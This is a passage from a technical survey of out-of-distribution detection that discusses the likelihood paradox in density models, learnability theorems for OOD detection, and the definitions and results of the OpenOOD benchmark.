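An inaccurate model of the ID distribution can also detect OOD data better than the true density. Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow model as the true ID distribution and trained a second model on 40,000 of its samples. With CelebA as the OOD data, the true density had an AUROC of 0.96 and the imperfect copy 0.98. This is possible because, when the ID and OOD distributions overlap, the best score is the ratio of their densities, and an error in the ID density can by chance bring it closer to that ratio. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) likewise reports cases where partly trained flows detect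 OOD images better than fully trained ones.

Their objection to the typical set itself is harder to answer. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set for 100 tosses consists of sequences with about 75 heads. It leaves out the sequence of 100 heads, even though that sequence is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of the 75-head sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability. The new set is also small and contains nearly all the probability, so those properties are no reason to prefer the typical set.

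If estimation error is to blame, it must still leave the model good at generating images. Zhang and colleagues show how small such an error can be. Suppose the true distribution covers a million photographs, all equally likely, and the model moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 pictures of house numbers. Each house number then has a probability of one in a million, and each photograph slightly less. The average log-likelihood of the photographs falls only from about −13.82 to −13.83. With 100 house numbers, moving 0.01% gives each the same one-in-a-million probability, and only one generated image in 10,000 would be a house number. Making a model better at generating images therefore may not make it better at detecting unfamiliar ones.

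Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, give a version for continuous data. They assume that ID and OOD images lie on separate surfaces, and that the OOD surface has fewer dimensions. For example, the ID data could form a thin sheet and the OOD data a thread far from it. If both are 0.0005 units thick and extend about one unit in their other directions, a model that puts 0.1% of its probability on the thread gives the thread twice the sheet's density. Their detector therefore also estimates the number of directions in which the model's density spreads around an input, and flags inputs for which that number is low.

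This explains how a model can make such an error, but not why the error occurs on simple images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which are much the same in many datasets. Lu and colleagues found more direct evidence by training models on a single image, the one that the fully trained models had given the lowest density. That image was complicated, so the new models were never trained on a simple one. The new models' rankings of the test images still correlated with those of the fully trained models at 0.94 to 0.96 for iGPT and 0.84 to 0.89 for Glow, but at only 0.13 for PixelCNN++.

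So for iGPT and Glow, much of the ordering comes from the network and its training rather than from the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs. This favours the estimation-error explanation, but it does not establish the true density of a house-number image.

### What entropy adds

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the gap in average log-likelihood into parts. With P as the ID distribution, Q as the OOD distribution and p as the model,

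ID average − OOD average = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

H is entropy, which is lower for less varied data. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model matches the distribution and grows as the match gets worse. A perfect model has KL(P‖p) = 0. If the supports of P and Q are disjoint, it also has an infinite KL(Q‖p), so the ID data have a higher average log-likelihood however simple the OOD data are. If the supports overlap, KL(Q‖p) can be too small to make up for the difference in entropy. For the two Gaussians, KL(Q‖p) is 977 and the entropy difference is −2,129, so the gap is −1,152. Low OOD entropy can therefore make a likelihood test fail only if the supports overlap or the model is wrong.

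Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use this to build a detector. They add noise to every test image, with more noise for images that a separate, pretrained network rates as less similar to the ID data. The noise raises the entropy of the OOD images, so the flow rates them as less likely than ID images, as expected. The detector worked about as well when they gave the flow only the noise, without the image. In that version the flow only measures how strong the noise is, and all the detector's information about the image comes from the pretrained network.

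### No score works against every distribution

Zhang and colleagues also prove that for any detection score that gives different inputs the same value often enough, there is an OOD distribution against which it does no better than chance. Their example uses a two-dimensional standard Gaussian as the ID distribution and its exact density as the score. They make the OOD data by moving every sample onto a diagonal line through the centre, keeping its distance from the centre the same. The density depends only on that distance, so the ID and OOD scores have the same distribution and AUROC is 0.5. The typicality test also fails because it uses the same density.

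Anyone who plotted the points could tell a line from a round cloud. A score based on distance from the diagonal would work very well here, but it would fail on some other OOD distribution. The theorem does not provide a single OOD distribution on which every score fails.

Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) extend the result in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showing that a single score can also fail to tell two different OOD distributions apart. They recommend computing several statistics for each image. This reduces the problem, but the same construction works against any list of statistics whose values are the same for enough different inputs.

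All these constructions rearrange probability inside the ID support. If OOD data must come from outside that support, the true ID density separates OOD from ID inputs perfectly, because it is zero for every OOD input and positive for the ID ones.

### The same cubes, measured three ways

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that likelihood can fail even without estimation error, because densities depend on the coordinates. Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges between 0 and 1 metre long, and the edge length x has density 2x. An inspector could instead record the area of a face, x², or the volume, x³, since any one of these measurements determines the other two. The density of the new measurement is the density of x divided by the rate at which the new measurement changes with x, which is 2x for area and 3x² for volume.

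| Edge of the cube | Density by edge length | Density by face area | Density by volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.4 | 1 | 3.33 |
| 0.9 m | 1.8 | 1 | 0.74 |

The small cube looks more unusual when measured by edge length, and the large one does when measured by volume. All cubes are equally likely when measured by face area, so neither a likelihood test nor a typicality test can flag any of them. The inspector knows the exact distribution in all three cases.

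Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give data points almost any densities, in any number of dimensions. Pixel values are one possible choice of coordinates, and they depend on how the camera encodes brightness and on the method used to shrink the image.

The ratio of the ID and OOD densities does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing coordinates divides both densities by the same number at each point. Ranking by ID density alone is equivalent to ranking by this ratio with uniform noise as the OOD distribution. But which noise is uniform depends on the coordinates. For example, noise that is uniform in a cube's edge length is not uniform in its volume. Choosing coordinates therefore also means choosing an OOD distribution, usually unintentionally. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) chose different coordinates in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion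 Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, modelling the density of a pretrained network's features instead of pixels.

Zhang and colleagues reply that a density of zero stays zero in any coordinates, so changing coordinates can never give points outside the support a higher density than points inside it. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either dataset makes the supports overlap. They also point out that deep density models in practice spread some probability over the whole input space. No image then has a density of exactly zero, so Zhang and colleagues' argument does not apply to these models.

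### Faulty detector or faulty definition?

Any claim about whether the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN are disjoint is still an assumption. This disputed question may also matter less than it seems, because adding noise too faint to see would make disjoint supports overlap but would hardly change how well the best possible detector could separate the two datasets.

How to interpret an AUROC of 0.105 depends on whether the in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) data are assumed to have overlapping supports. If the supports are disjoint, the true ID density would give an AUROC of 1, so the whole shortfall is due to the model's error. If they overlap, even a perfect model might have an AUROC this low, and the mistake would be to define OOD inputs as those with a low ID density.

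Kamkari and colleagues found that a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave MNIST digits a higher likelihood than it gave its own samples. If we take those samples as the ID data, the flow's density is exactly right by construction, and flagging low likelihoods still fails. The definition can therefore fail for image distributions as well as for textbook Gaussians. The same may not be true of real photographs of clothing, whose true density is unknown.

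A model can still be useful for detection when its likelihoods fail to identify unfamiliar images. Bomatter and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 model backwards to turn each test image into 3,072 numbers, then tested whether these looked like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. Against SVHN, this test had an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.105 for the same model's likelihood. Against CelebA it reached only 0.671, and some ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with large plain backgrounds also failed the test.

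## Proofs about when detection can be learned

Even if everyone agreed on whether the supports of two datasets overlap, a developer would still have to learn a detector from a finite set of ID samples. Learning theorists study whether any algorithm can do this. Fang, Li and colleagues gave the first general answers, most of them negative, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended the work to AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

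### What counts as learning

A learner here is any procedure that turns training samples into a detection rule. It picks the rule from a hypothesis class, such as all the rules that a network of a certain size can compute. Fang and colleagues let rules assign ID classes as well, but most of the difficulty already appears when a rule only accepts or rejects. The risk of such a rule is its overall error rate:

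risk = (1 − α) · R_in + α · R_out

R_in is the share of ID inputs it rejects, R_out is the share of OOD inputs it accepts, and α is the OOD share.

The learner receives n ID samples and no OOD samples. It must work for every pair of ID and OOD distributions in a collection called the domain space. Detection is learnable if the learner's expected risk exceeds the lowest risk in the hypothesis class by at most ε(n), where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows and is the same for every pair.

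This definition compares the learner with the best available rule, so a learner can succeed even with a high risk if no rule does better. The learner must also work without knowing the OOD share α, because ID samples carry no information about it. Fang and colleagues therefore concentrate on domain spaces that contain each pair at every α in [0, 1).

### Straight lines and a bent curve

For a fixed rule, R_in and R_out don't change with α, so a plot of its risk against α is a straight line. The learner's expected risk also plots as a straight line, because its training data don't depend on α. The lowest possible risk may plot as a curve, since different rules may be best at different values of α. As the training set grows, the learner's straight lines can only approach another straight line, so detection is not learnable if the plot of the lowest possible risk is curved.

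Fang and colleagues call this requirement the linear condition:

lowest risk at α = (1 − α) · lowest R_in + α · lowest R_out

Suppose the ID and OOD distributions are identical. Accepting every input gives an R_in of 0, and rejecting every input gives an R_out of 0, so the right-hand side is 0 for every α. But a rule that accepts a fraction v of the inputs has a risk of (1 − α)(1 − v) + αv, which is 0.5 at α = 0.5 for every v. The lowest possible risk is the smaller of α and 1 − α, which rises until α = 0.5 and then falls.

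Partial overlap has the same effect whenever the hypothesis class can bring each of the two errors to zero separately. In an experiment with overlapping data, Fang and colleagues trained an energy-based detector on 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 samples. The detector's risk formed a straight line at every sample size, while the lowest possible risk formed a bent one. They also prove that if the domain space contains every pair of distributions, detection is not learnable with any hypothesis class that can divide inputs into ID and OOD in at least two ways.

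The obstacle in these cases is that the OOD share, α, is unknown. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that overlap need not prevent learning if α is known. If the in-distribution and OOD distributions are identical and α = 0.1, a learner that accepts every input has the lowest possible risk, 0.1, so it satisfies the definition of learnability without detecting anything.

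*GradPCA* (2025), like the work of Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, proves that for any given detector, some OOD distribution reduces it to random guessing. An OOD distribution identical to the ID one has this effect. *GradPCA* uses the theorem to argue for defining OOD data by support instead. That definition rules out identical distributions, but it does not make detection learnable.

### Disjoint supports and too few rules

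The VC dimension of a hypothesis class measures the flexibility of the class. It is the largest number of points that the rules in the class can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. For example, if each rule accepts one interval on a line, there are rules that accept both of the points 1 and 2, only 1, only 2, and neither. But with any three points, an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, so the VC dimension of intervals is 2.

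In ordinary supervised learning with two classes, a hypothesis class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. For OOD detection, a finite VC dimension can make learning impossible. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable over all pairs with disjoint supports if three conditions hold:

- the hypothesis class has a finite VC dimension;
- for every input, some rule in the class rejects it;
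- there is no upper limit on how many inputs a single rule can accept.

The linear condition can fail even when the ID and OOD supports are disjoint. Suppose a detector accepts inputs inside one interval and rejects the rest. If ID inputs are 1 or 3 with equal probability and every OOD input is 2, an interval containing 1 and 3 accepts all the ID inputs, and an interval that excludes 2 rejects all the OOD inputs. Either error can therefore be zero, but not both at once, because any interval containing 1 and 3 also contains 2. With α = 0.5, the lowest risk is 0.25, from an interval that contains 1 or 3 but not 2.

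The same reasoning works for any class that meets the three conditions. Take eleven points that some rule in the class accepts, and let the ID data be spread over some of them. The OOD distribution might produce only one of the remaining points, and the learner can't tell which from the ID samples, so to succeed it must reject all of them. Since any subset of the points could be the ID one, the class needs a rule for every way of dividing ten of the points into accepted and rejected, with the eleventh always accepted. Its VC dimension must then be at least 10. Starting with more points raises this bound without limit, so no finite VC dimension is enough.

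### Finite inputs and compatible rules

A larger hypothesis class solves the problem if there are finitely many possible inputs. For one ID class, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is then learnable over all disjoint pairs if and only if the hypothesis class contains every possible rule, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. (The proof assumes that some rule accepts everything and that every input has a rule that rejects it.)

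A learner can succeed here by memorising its training set, accepting the inputs in it and rejecting all others. With disjoint supports, it never accepts an OOD input, and its only errors are on ID inputs it hasn't seen. An input with probability p is missing from n samples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected R_in, which is at most 1/(e·n), where e is about 2.718. If a chatbot can receive only 1,000 different messages, 10,000 samples therefore keep the learner's expected R_in below 3.7%, whatever the ID distribution is.

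Digital images are also finite in number, so the theorem technically covers them. But there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of CIFAR size, and a detector that accepts only exact copies of its training images is useless.

For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that some architecture makes detection learnable over all disjoint pairs if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They present this as theoretical support for detectors based on softmax confidence and energy, because the result also holds for networks with those scores. This support is limited because the theorem shows only that some learner can choose a good rule from those that such networks can represent. It does not show that ordinary training of a classifier finds one.

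Restricting the ID distributions to a finite list can also make learning possible. The learner can then use the samples to identify which ID distribution it has. It still doesn't know the OOD distribution, so it needs one rule that works for every OOD distribution that could be paired with that ID distribution. The compatibility condition requires that, for each ID distribution and any margin ε > 0, some rule in the class has an R_in within ε of the lowest possible and an R_out within ε of the lowest possible for every OOD distribution paired with that ID distribution.

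Suppose every ID input is 2 and OOD inputs are either always 1 or always 3. If each rule accepts everything on one side of a threshold, "accept 2 and above" is perfect when OOD inputs are 1, and "accept 2 and below" is perfect when they are 3. The linear condition holds in both cases, but compatibility fails because no single rule accepts 2 and rejects both 1 and 3. If rules can also accept intervals, compatibility holds because the interval from 1.5 to 2.5 works in both cases.

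Fang and colleagues prove that, for bounded inputs and a finite list of ID distributions, compatibility is necessary and sufficient. They consider this setting realistic because researchers have only a limited number of ID datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, the theorem requires the list of distributions to be fixed in advance. A hospital that collects 5,000 brain scans has one dataset, but the distribution behind it could be any of infinitely many.

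Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable for continuous inputs under certain conditions. They assume that an equal mixture of the ID and OOD distributions has a density between two fixed positive limits throughout a region of finite size. They also assume that each pair of distributions has a perfect detection rule and that the hypothesis class is not too flexible. The density condition means that the two distributions together fill the region, so any sizeable area without ID samples probably belongs to the OOD distribution. In practice, OOD inputs rarely fill all the space that the ID data leave empty.

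### The same questions for AUROC

AUROC does not depend on α, so overlap between the ID and OOD distributions in a single known pair does not prevent learning. The learner can return the best score for that pair, even if its AUROC is only 0.6. Learning becomes difficult when the same ID distribution could be paired with different OOD distributions.

For a fixed score, AUROC against an equal mixture of two OOD distributions is the average of its AUROCs against each. Fang and colleagues show that if detection is learnable, the best possible AUROC against any mixture of two OOD distributions must likewise be the weighted average of the best AUROCs against each. The earlier example, in which OOD inputs overlap one end or the other of the ID interval, violates this condition. The best AUROC is 0.98 against either OOD distribution alone, but 0.96 against an equal mixture of them. A learner that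 sees only ID data must return the same score in both cases. The average of its two AUROCs can be at most 0.96, so in at least one case it falls at least 0.02 short of the best, however many samples it has.

The other results for AUROC are similar. Detection is not learnable over all disjoint pairs if the scoring class has finite VC dimension and the number of possible inputs is large enough relative to that dimension. When the number of inputs is finite, detection is learnable if and only if the class contains a score with an AUROC of 1 for every pair. Both theorems assume that for every input, some score in the class ranks that input below all others. Fang and colleagues have no AUROC version of the compatibility theorem.

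### A hole too small to notice

The theorem about finite VC dimension leaves open whether a learner that can return any rule could handle all disjoint pairs. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that it could not. They also relax the definition of learning. Fang and colleagues' definition is uniform, meaning that one sample size is enough for every pair in the domain space. In non-uniform learning, the learner determines when it has enough samples, and that number may depend on the ID distribution. It only has to stop eventually and return a rule that, with high probability, has close to the lowest possible risk.

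(Their definition of the 0-1 loss has its equality reversed, so that a correct answer costs 1 and a wrong one 0. The proofs use the usual version, in which errors cost 1.)

The argument uses a hole in the ID support that is too small to detect from the samples. Suppose the ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except for a hole one millionth wide, and every OOD input is the point at the centre of the hole. The supports are disjoint, and a rule that rejects only that point is perfect. Suppose a learner draws 10,000 samples. Even without the hole, the chance that any of them would land in that millionth of the interval is at most 1%. The samples therefore look almost exactly like samples from an interval with no hole, and they give essentially no information about where the hole is.

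Say the learner returns a rule that accepts a fraction v of the interval. Averaged over all possible positions of the hole, the rule accepts the OOD point with probability v and rejects a share 1 − v of the ID inputs. Its average risk is about

(1 − α)(1 − v) + αv

This is the same formula as for identical distributions, and it is at least the smaller of α and 1 − α. So for some position of the hole, the learner does hardly any better than the better of two trivial rules, accepting everything and rejecting everything. Garov and Chaudhuri's lower bound of α(1 − α) is weaker because they bound the two kinds of error on different pairs. With α = 0.1, their bound is 0.09 and the averaging argument gives about 0.1.

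Letting the learner choose its own sample size doesn't help. On an interval without a hole, the learner must eventually stop, so it almost certainly stops within some number of samples M. It will then miss a hole much narrower than 1/M.

Garov and Chaudhuri use this kind of construction to disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if the hypothesis class is learnable in ordinary supervised learning and always contains a rule that nearly minimises both errors. The class of rules that accept every point between 0 and 1 except one has a VC dimension of just 1, and for each pair in the example, it contains a perfect rule, but detection is still not learnable.

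### Learning from positive examples alone

An older branch of learning theory explains why such a simple class fails. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026), Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues study learners that receive only positive examples of a category but must also recognise negative ones. They note that OOD detection with a single ID class can be seen as this kind of problem, with ID inputs as the positive examples.

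A cautious learner can consider every rule in the class that accepts all the samples, and accept only the inputs that all of these rules accept. If the true rule is in the class, this learner never accepts an input that the true rule rejects. According to a theorem from the 1980s that Ben-David and colleagues restate, uniform learning is possible if and only if the collection of sets formed by intersecting finitely many rules has finite VC dimension.

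Intersecting two intervals gives another interval or nothing, so intervals remain learnable. If each rule leaves out one point, intersecting such rules gives rules that leave out any finite set of points. The resulting rules can divide any number of points in every possible way, so their VC dimension is infinite.

The theorem allows the learner to return a rule outside the original class. A proper learner must return a rule from the class, which can put it at a disadvantage. In the example with ID inputs of 2 and one-sided threshold rules, the cautious answer is to accept only 2, but no threshold rule does that. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, every learnable class can be learned by a proper learner.

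Proper learners can sometimes get around this by choosing at random. One class in the paper contains the sets {1}, {2} and {1, 2, i} for every whole number i ≥ 3. If the samples contain many 1s and many 2s but nothing else, the cautious answer {1, 2} is not in the class. A learner can instead return {1, 2, i} with i picked at random from 1,000 numbers, so it wrongly accepts any particular number with a probability of at most 0.1%. Ben-David and colleagues prove that uniform proper learning is possible exactly when the class has a finite VC dimension and the learner can always randomize so that it is unlikely to wrongly accept any particular point.

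### A gap, a smooth density or a convex support

Garov and Chaudhuri base their own learners on a similarly cautious procedure. It accepts an input only if the input lies outside the OOD support in every pair of ID and OOD distributions that could have produced the samples, so it never accepts an OOD input. If we know only that the supports are disjoint, any input other than the samples might be OOD, so the procedure accepts only the samples. For continuous data, it then rejects practically every new ID input, though further assumptions let it accept more.

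Suppose the ID and OOD supports are more than a known distance τ apart. A learner can then safely accept every input within τ of an ID sample. With τ = 0.2 and samples at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, it accepts the intervals from 0 to 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.7 to 1.1, which together cover everything from 0 to 1.1. If τ were 0.1, it would accept only 0.1 to 0.3, 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.8 to 1.0, and it would need more samples to fill the gaps.

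The guarantee depends on τ being correct. If the developer assumes a gap of 0.2 but OOD inputs can occur at 1.05, the learner accepts them. Estimating τ from data is risky because the closest ID and OOD samples are usually farther apart than the supports, and never closer. If the ID support ends at 1 and the OOD support starts at 1.01, the true gap is 0.01, but the three ID samples above and a single OOD sample at 1.3 would give a measured gap of 0.4.

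Smooth densities can replace the gap. Garov and Chaudhuri assume that either the ID or the OOD density is Hölder continuous, which limits how much it can change over a given distance:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · |x − y|^γ

The learner has to know the constants C and γ. Suppose the OOD density on a line satisfies this condition with C = 4 and γ = 1. The density is zero at every ID point, so at a distance t from one it is at most 4t. An interval reaching 0.01 to either side of an ID sample therefore contains at most 0.04% of OOD inputs. Fifty such intervals could cover an ID support of length 1 while accepting at most 2% of OOD inputs. If the intervals were half as wide, the learner would need a hundred, but each would contain at most 0.01% of OOD inputs, so together they would accept at most 1%.

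If the ID density is the one assumed to be smooth, it must be low near any OOD point. The learner then divides the space into small cells and accepts those with enough samples. It rejects some rare ID inputs near the edge of the support, but these make up little of the ID distribution.

Garov and Chaudhuri overstate how widely the smoothness assumption holds when they write that most standard distributions for natural data, such as the Gaussian, beta and exponential, satisfy it for suitable constants. An exponential density jumps from zero to its maximum at the edge of its support. A Gaussian is smooth, but its support is the whole space, so no OOD distribution can be disjoint from it.

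Another possible assumption is that the ID support is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The learner can then safely accept the convex hull of the samples, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all. For the samples at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, this is the interval from 0.2 to 0.9. For any distribution on a line, the hull of n samples leaves out on average at most 2/(n + 1) of the ID inputs, or 2% for 99 samples.

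In two or more dimensions, convexity alone is not enough. If nearly all ID inputs lie exactly on the edge of a disc, the hull of the samples is a polygon that touches the edge only at those samples, so it excludes nearly all ID inputs. This problem disappears if the ID distribution has a density, because the edge has zero area and therefore zero probability.

Convexity is implausible for raw images. If the support of CIFAR-10 were convex in pixel space, it would include the average of any two of its photographs, which would look like a double exposure. The earlier example from *Local Support Learning* also violates convexity, because its training data lie in two separate intervals whose convex hull includes the gap between them.

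### How many samples are enough?

The table lists Garov and Chaudhuri's main results. All rows assume disjoint supports.

| Further assumption | Learnable if the sample size may depend on the ID distribution? | Learnable with one sample size for all pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Known gap between the supports | Yes | Yes, if there is a known limit on the size of the ID support; otherwise not in general |
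| Smooth ID or OOD density | Yes | Yes, if there is a known limit on the size of the ID support; otherwise not in general |
| Convex ID support | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| Convex ID support with a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even with such a limit |

A no-free-lunch theorem for OOD detection gives the negative results in the last column that don't follow from the middle column. The theorem uses a VC dimension for domain spaces, the largest number of points that the pairs can divide between the ID and OOD supports in every possible way. If this dimension is infinite and the domain space allows probability to be distributed freely within each support, uniform learning is impossible.

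The proof is a counting argument about 300 small clusters of inputs, far apart from one another. The ID distribution is spread evenly over 200 of them and the OOD distribution over the other 100, but the learner isn't given this division. Its 100 samples cover at most 100 ID clusters, which leaves at least 200 clusters unseen, 100 of them OOD. If the learner accepts all the unseen clusters, it accepts every OOD input and its risk is α. If it rejects them all, it rejects at least half the ID inputs and its risk is at least (1 − α)/2. Mixing the two strategies doesn't help on average. With α = 0.5, the risk is at least 0.25. The same bound holds for any larger fixed sample size on a domain with enough clusters.

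The gap between clusters can be arbitrarily wide if there is room for enough clusters, but limiting the size of the ID support removes that room. On a line with τ = 0.2 and an ID support less than 1 unit across, Garov and Chaudhuri's proof divides the possible area into at most ten cells, each small enough that one sample makes the whole cell safe to accept. About 1,060 samples are then enough to keep R_in below 5% with 95% probability. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image, with the same ratio of size to gap, the limit from the same formula is more than 10⁸⁴⁰⁰ cells. Data that occupy only a small part of that space would need far fewer samples than this bound, but the theorem gives no useful sample size for real images.

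A non-uniform learner doesn't need the limit because it can estimate the size of the support from the samples. It measures the distance from its first sample to the farthest of the next N samples, and ignores everything beyond that distance. Sixty samples are enough to give a 95% probability that this leaves out at most 5% of ID inputs. The distance determines how large an area the learner has to cover, so the learner can calculate how many more samples it needs. A developer can't know the total in advance, but will know when the learner has finished.

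The converse of the no-free-lunch theorem is false. In the example with the tiny hole, the OOD support is always a single point, so the domain space has a VC dimension of 1, but detection is still not learnable, even non-uniformly.

### What the proofs mean for benchmark scores

A proof that no learner can handle all disjoint pairs is consistent with an AUROC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, because the impossibility theorems concern the worst pair in a domain space and a benchmark tests a few particular pairs. For any single pair with disjoint supports, a perfect rule exists, and a lucky or well-designed learner may come close to it.

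Fang and colleagues suggest that in far-OOD benchmarks, where the datasets differ in both content and style, there is a gap between the supports of the ID and OOD data. They point out that a nearest-neighbour detector can then succeed if the inputs are bounded and the ID classes are themselves learnable. The supports of near-OOD pairs may overlap, and the impossibility results could then apply. They write that it is an open question whether near-OOD detection is feasible in general.

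A high score on one pair of ID and OOD distributions doesn't guarantee a high score on another. If the ID inputs lie between 0 and 1, the learner that accepts everything from 0 to 1.1 would get a perfect result on OOD inputs between 2 and 3, but it would accept all OOD inputs between 1.05 and 1.1. Neither OOD distribution overlaps the ID distribution, and the training samples would be the same in both cases. Only the assumption of a 0.2 gap rules out the second case, and the first test provides no evidence for that assumption.

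Adding OOD datasets makes a benchmark harder, but the number of pairs stays finite. If the supports are disjoint, one rule can reject every OOD dataset in the benchmark, for example by recognising each one. That rule satisfies the compatibility condition for those pairs but may fail on the next dataset. Lee and Kang's detectors had largely learned to recognise particular datasets, so this can happen in practice. Testing on a dataset that was not used to design or tune the detector gives better evidence, but it still covers only one more pair.

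The assumptions in the positive theorems are also hard to check on benchmark data. A gap in pixel space may vanish in a network's features through feature collapse. A developer who measures distances between features therefore has to show that the gap exists in feature space, for OOD inputs that are not yet available.

Garov and Chaudhuri think detectors may do well in practice partly because nobody picks the test pair to defeat them. They propose studying the average risk over pairs instead of the worst case, which requires specifying how likely each pair is. Benchmark scores would estimate this average only if the test datasets were a representative sample of those pairs, but researchers choose the datasets by hand.

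## What the OpenOOD and BROAD benchmarks count as OOD

Researchers who choose test datasets by hand still need a rule for what counts as OOD. In the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, an image is OOD if it shows something outside the classifier's list of classes. BROAD, a benchmark from the same period, also counts many images that show listed classes but look different from the training photographs. Flagging one of these images as OOD can therefore be right under BROAD and wrong under OpenOOD v1.5.

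### OpenOOD's definition

The Zhang and colleagues behind OpenOOD v1.5 (a different group from the Zhang of the typical-set debate) call a distribution OOD relative to an ID distribution if, for every δ between 0 and 1, there is a region D such that

P_OOD(D) > δ, and P_ID(D) < ε for every ε > 0

The second condition can hold for every ε only if ID data never fall in D. So there must be regions free of ID data that hold 90%, 99%, 99.9% and so on of the OOD data. Joining these regions gives a region with all of the OOD probability and none of the ID probability. This is the disjoint-support model again, except that the region consists of pairs (x, y) of an input and its label rather than inputs alone.

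With labels included, the message "How hot will it get?" can be ID when it is about the weather and OOD when it is about a frying pan, because its label differs. Any dataset whose labels are all new satisfies the definition, since D can be the set of all pairs with a new label. But a detector sees only the input, so a test set can meet the definition and still contain inputs that no detector could get right.

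Zhang and colleagues overstate the case when they say earlier work lacked such a definition. In 2020, Liu and colleagues defined OOD inputs as those outside R, and Fang and colleagues' 2022 theorems cover all pairs of distributions with disjoint supports. The new part of Zhang and colleagues' definition is that labels alone can separate OOD from in-distribution data, which neither earlier paper allows.

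Under a second definition, the detector's goal is to minimise the "open space risk". If the detector accepts a fraction T of ID inputs and a fraction F of OOD inputs, this risk is F / (F + T). In the ten-message example, the risk is zero at a threshold of 0.91, which accepts three weather questions and nothing else, and also at 0.97, which accepts only one weather question. The measure doesn't penalise a detector for rejecting nearly every input. In practice, the benchmark uses AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 instead.

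### From the definition to the datasets

OpenOOD v1.5 has four ID datasets. Two of them are ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200, a subset that needs less computing.

| ID data | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | OOD images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet |
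| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 images from OpenImage-O |

To keep the labels apart, the benchmark leaves out 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images whose content overlaps with CIFAR. (ID objects have still turned up in several of the ImageNet test sets.)

Near-OOD and far-OOD mean different things for CIFAR and ImageNet. For CIFAR, near-OOD sets show objects, as CIFAR does, and far-OOD sets show digits, textures or scenes. ImageNet's classes are too varied to group OOD sets this way, so Zhang and colleagues grouped them by how well existing detectors did on them. Their finding that near-OOD detection is harder than far-OOD detection therefore follows partly from this grouping on ImageNet.

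Developers tune a detector on the images in the last column and test it on the others. Similarly, if a method trains on OOD images, the classes of those images must not appear in the OOD test sets. The first version of OpenOOD broke this rule, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), Mondal, Xie and colleagues ran 22 detectors under this protocol on networks with standard training. The table gives AUROC for five of them. KNN uses the distance to the nearest training images in feature space. RMDS is the Mahalanobis score with a correction for the distance to the training data as a whole. ASH deletes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest. PLF, the new method, applies a piecewise linear function with three pieces to each feature and then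 computes the energy.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-1K, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
| KNN | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.711 / 0.902 |
| RMDS | 0.898 / 0.922 | 0.802 / 0.829 | 0.770 / 0.864 |
| ASH | 0.753 / 0.785 | 0.782 / 0.806 | 0.782 / 0.957 |
| PLF | 0.895 / 0.924 | 0.808 / 0.805 | 0.782 / 0.962 |

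KNN has the best average over all OOD sets on CIFAR-10 and comes 16th on ImageNet-1K. ASH is 17th on CIFAR-10 and second on ImageNet-1K. PLF is in the top three everywhere. (On ImageNet-200, Mondal and colleagues put ASH first with an average of 0.901, but that figure weights the far-OOD group as if it had four datasets, and it has three. With the right weights ASH gets 0.893 and PLF, at 0.896, is first.)

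On ImageNet-1K, PLF beats the 2016 softmax baseline by 0.11 on far-OOD data but by only 0.02 on near-OOD data. Training with AugMix and keeping softmax confidence as the score adds only about 0.015 on near-OOD data. Changing both the training and the score helped more. Zhang and colleagues had already reached 0.822 in 2024 by applying ASH to a network trained with AugMix.

### Known classes that look different

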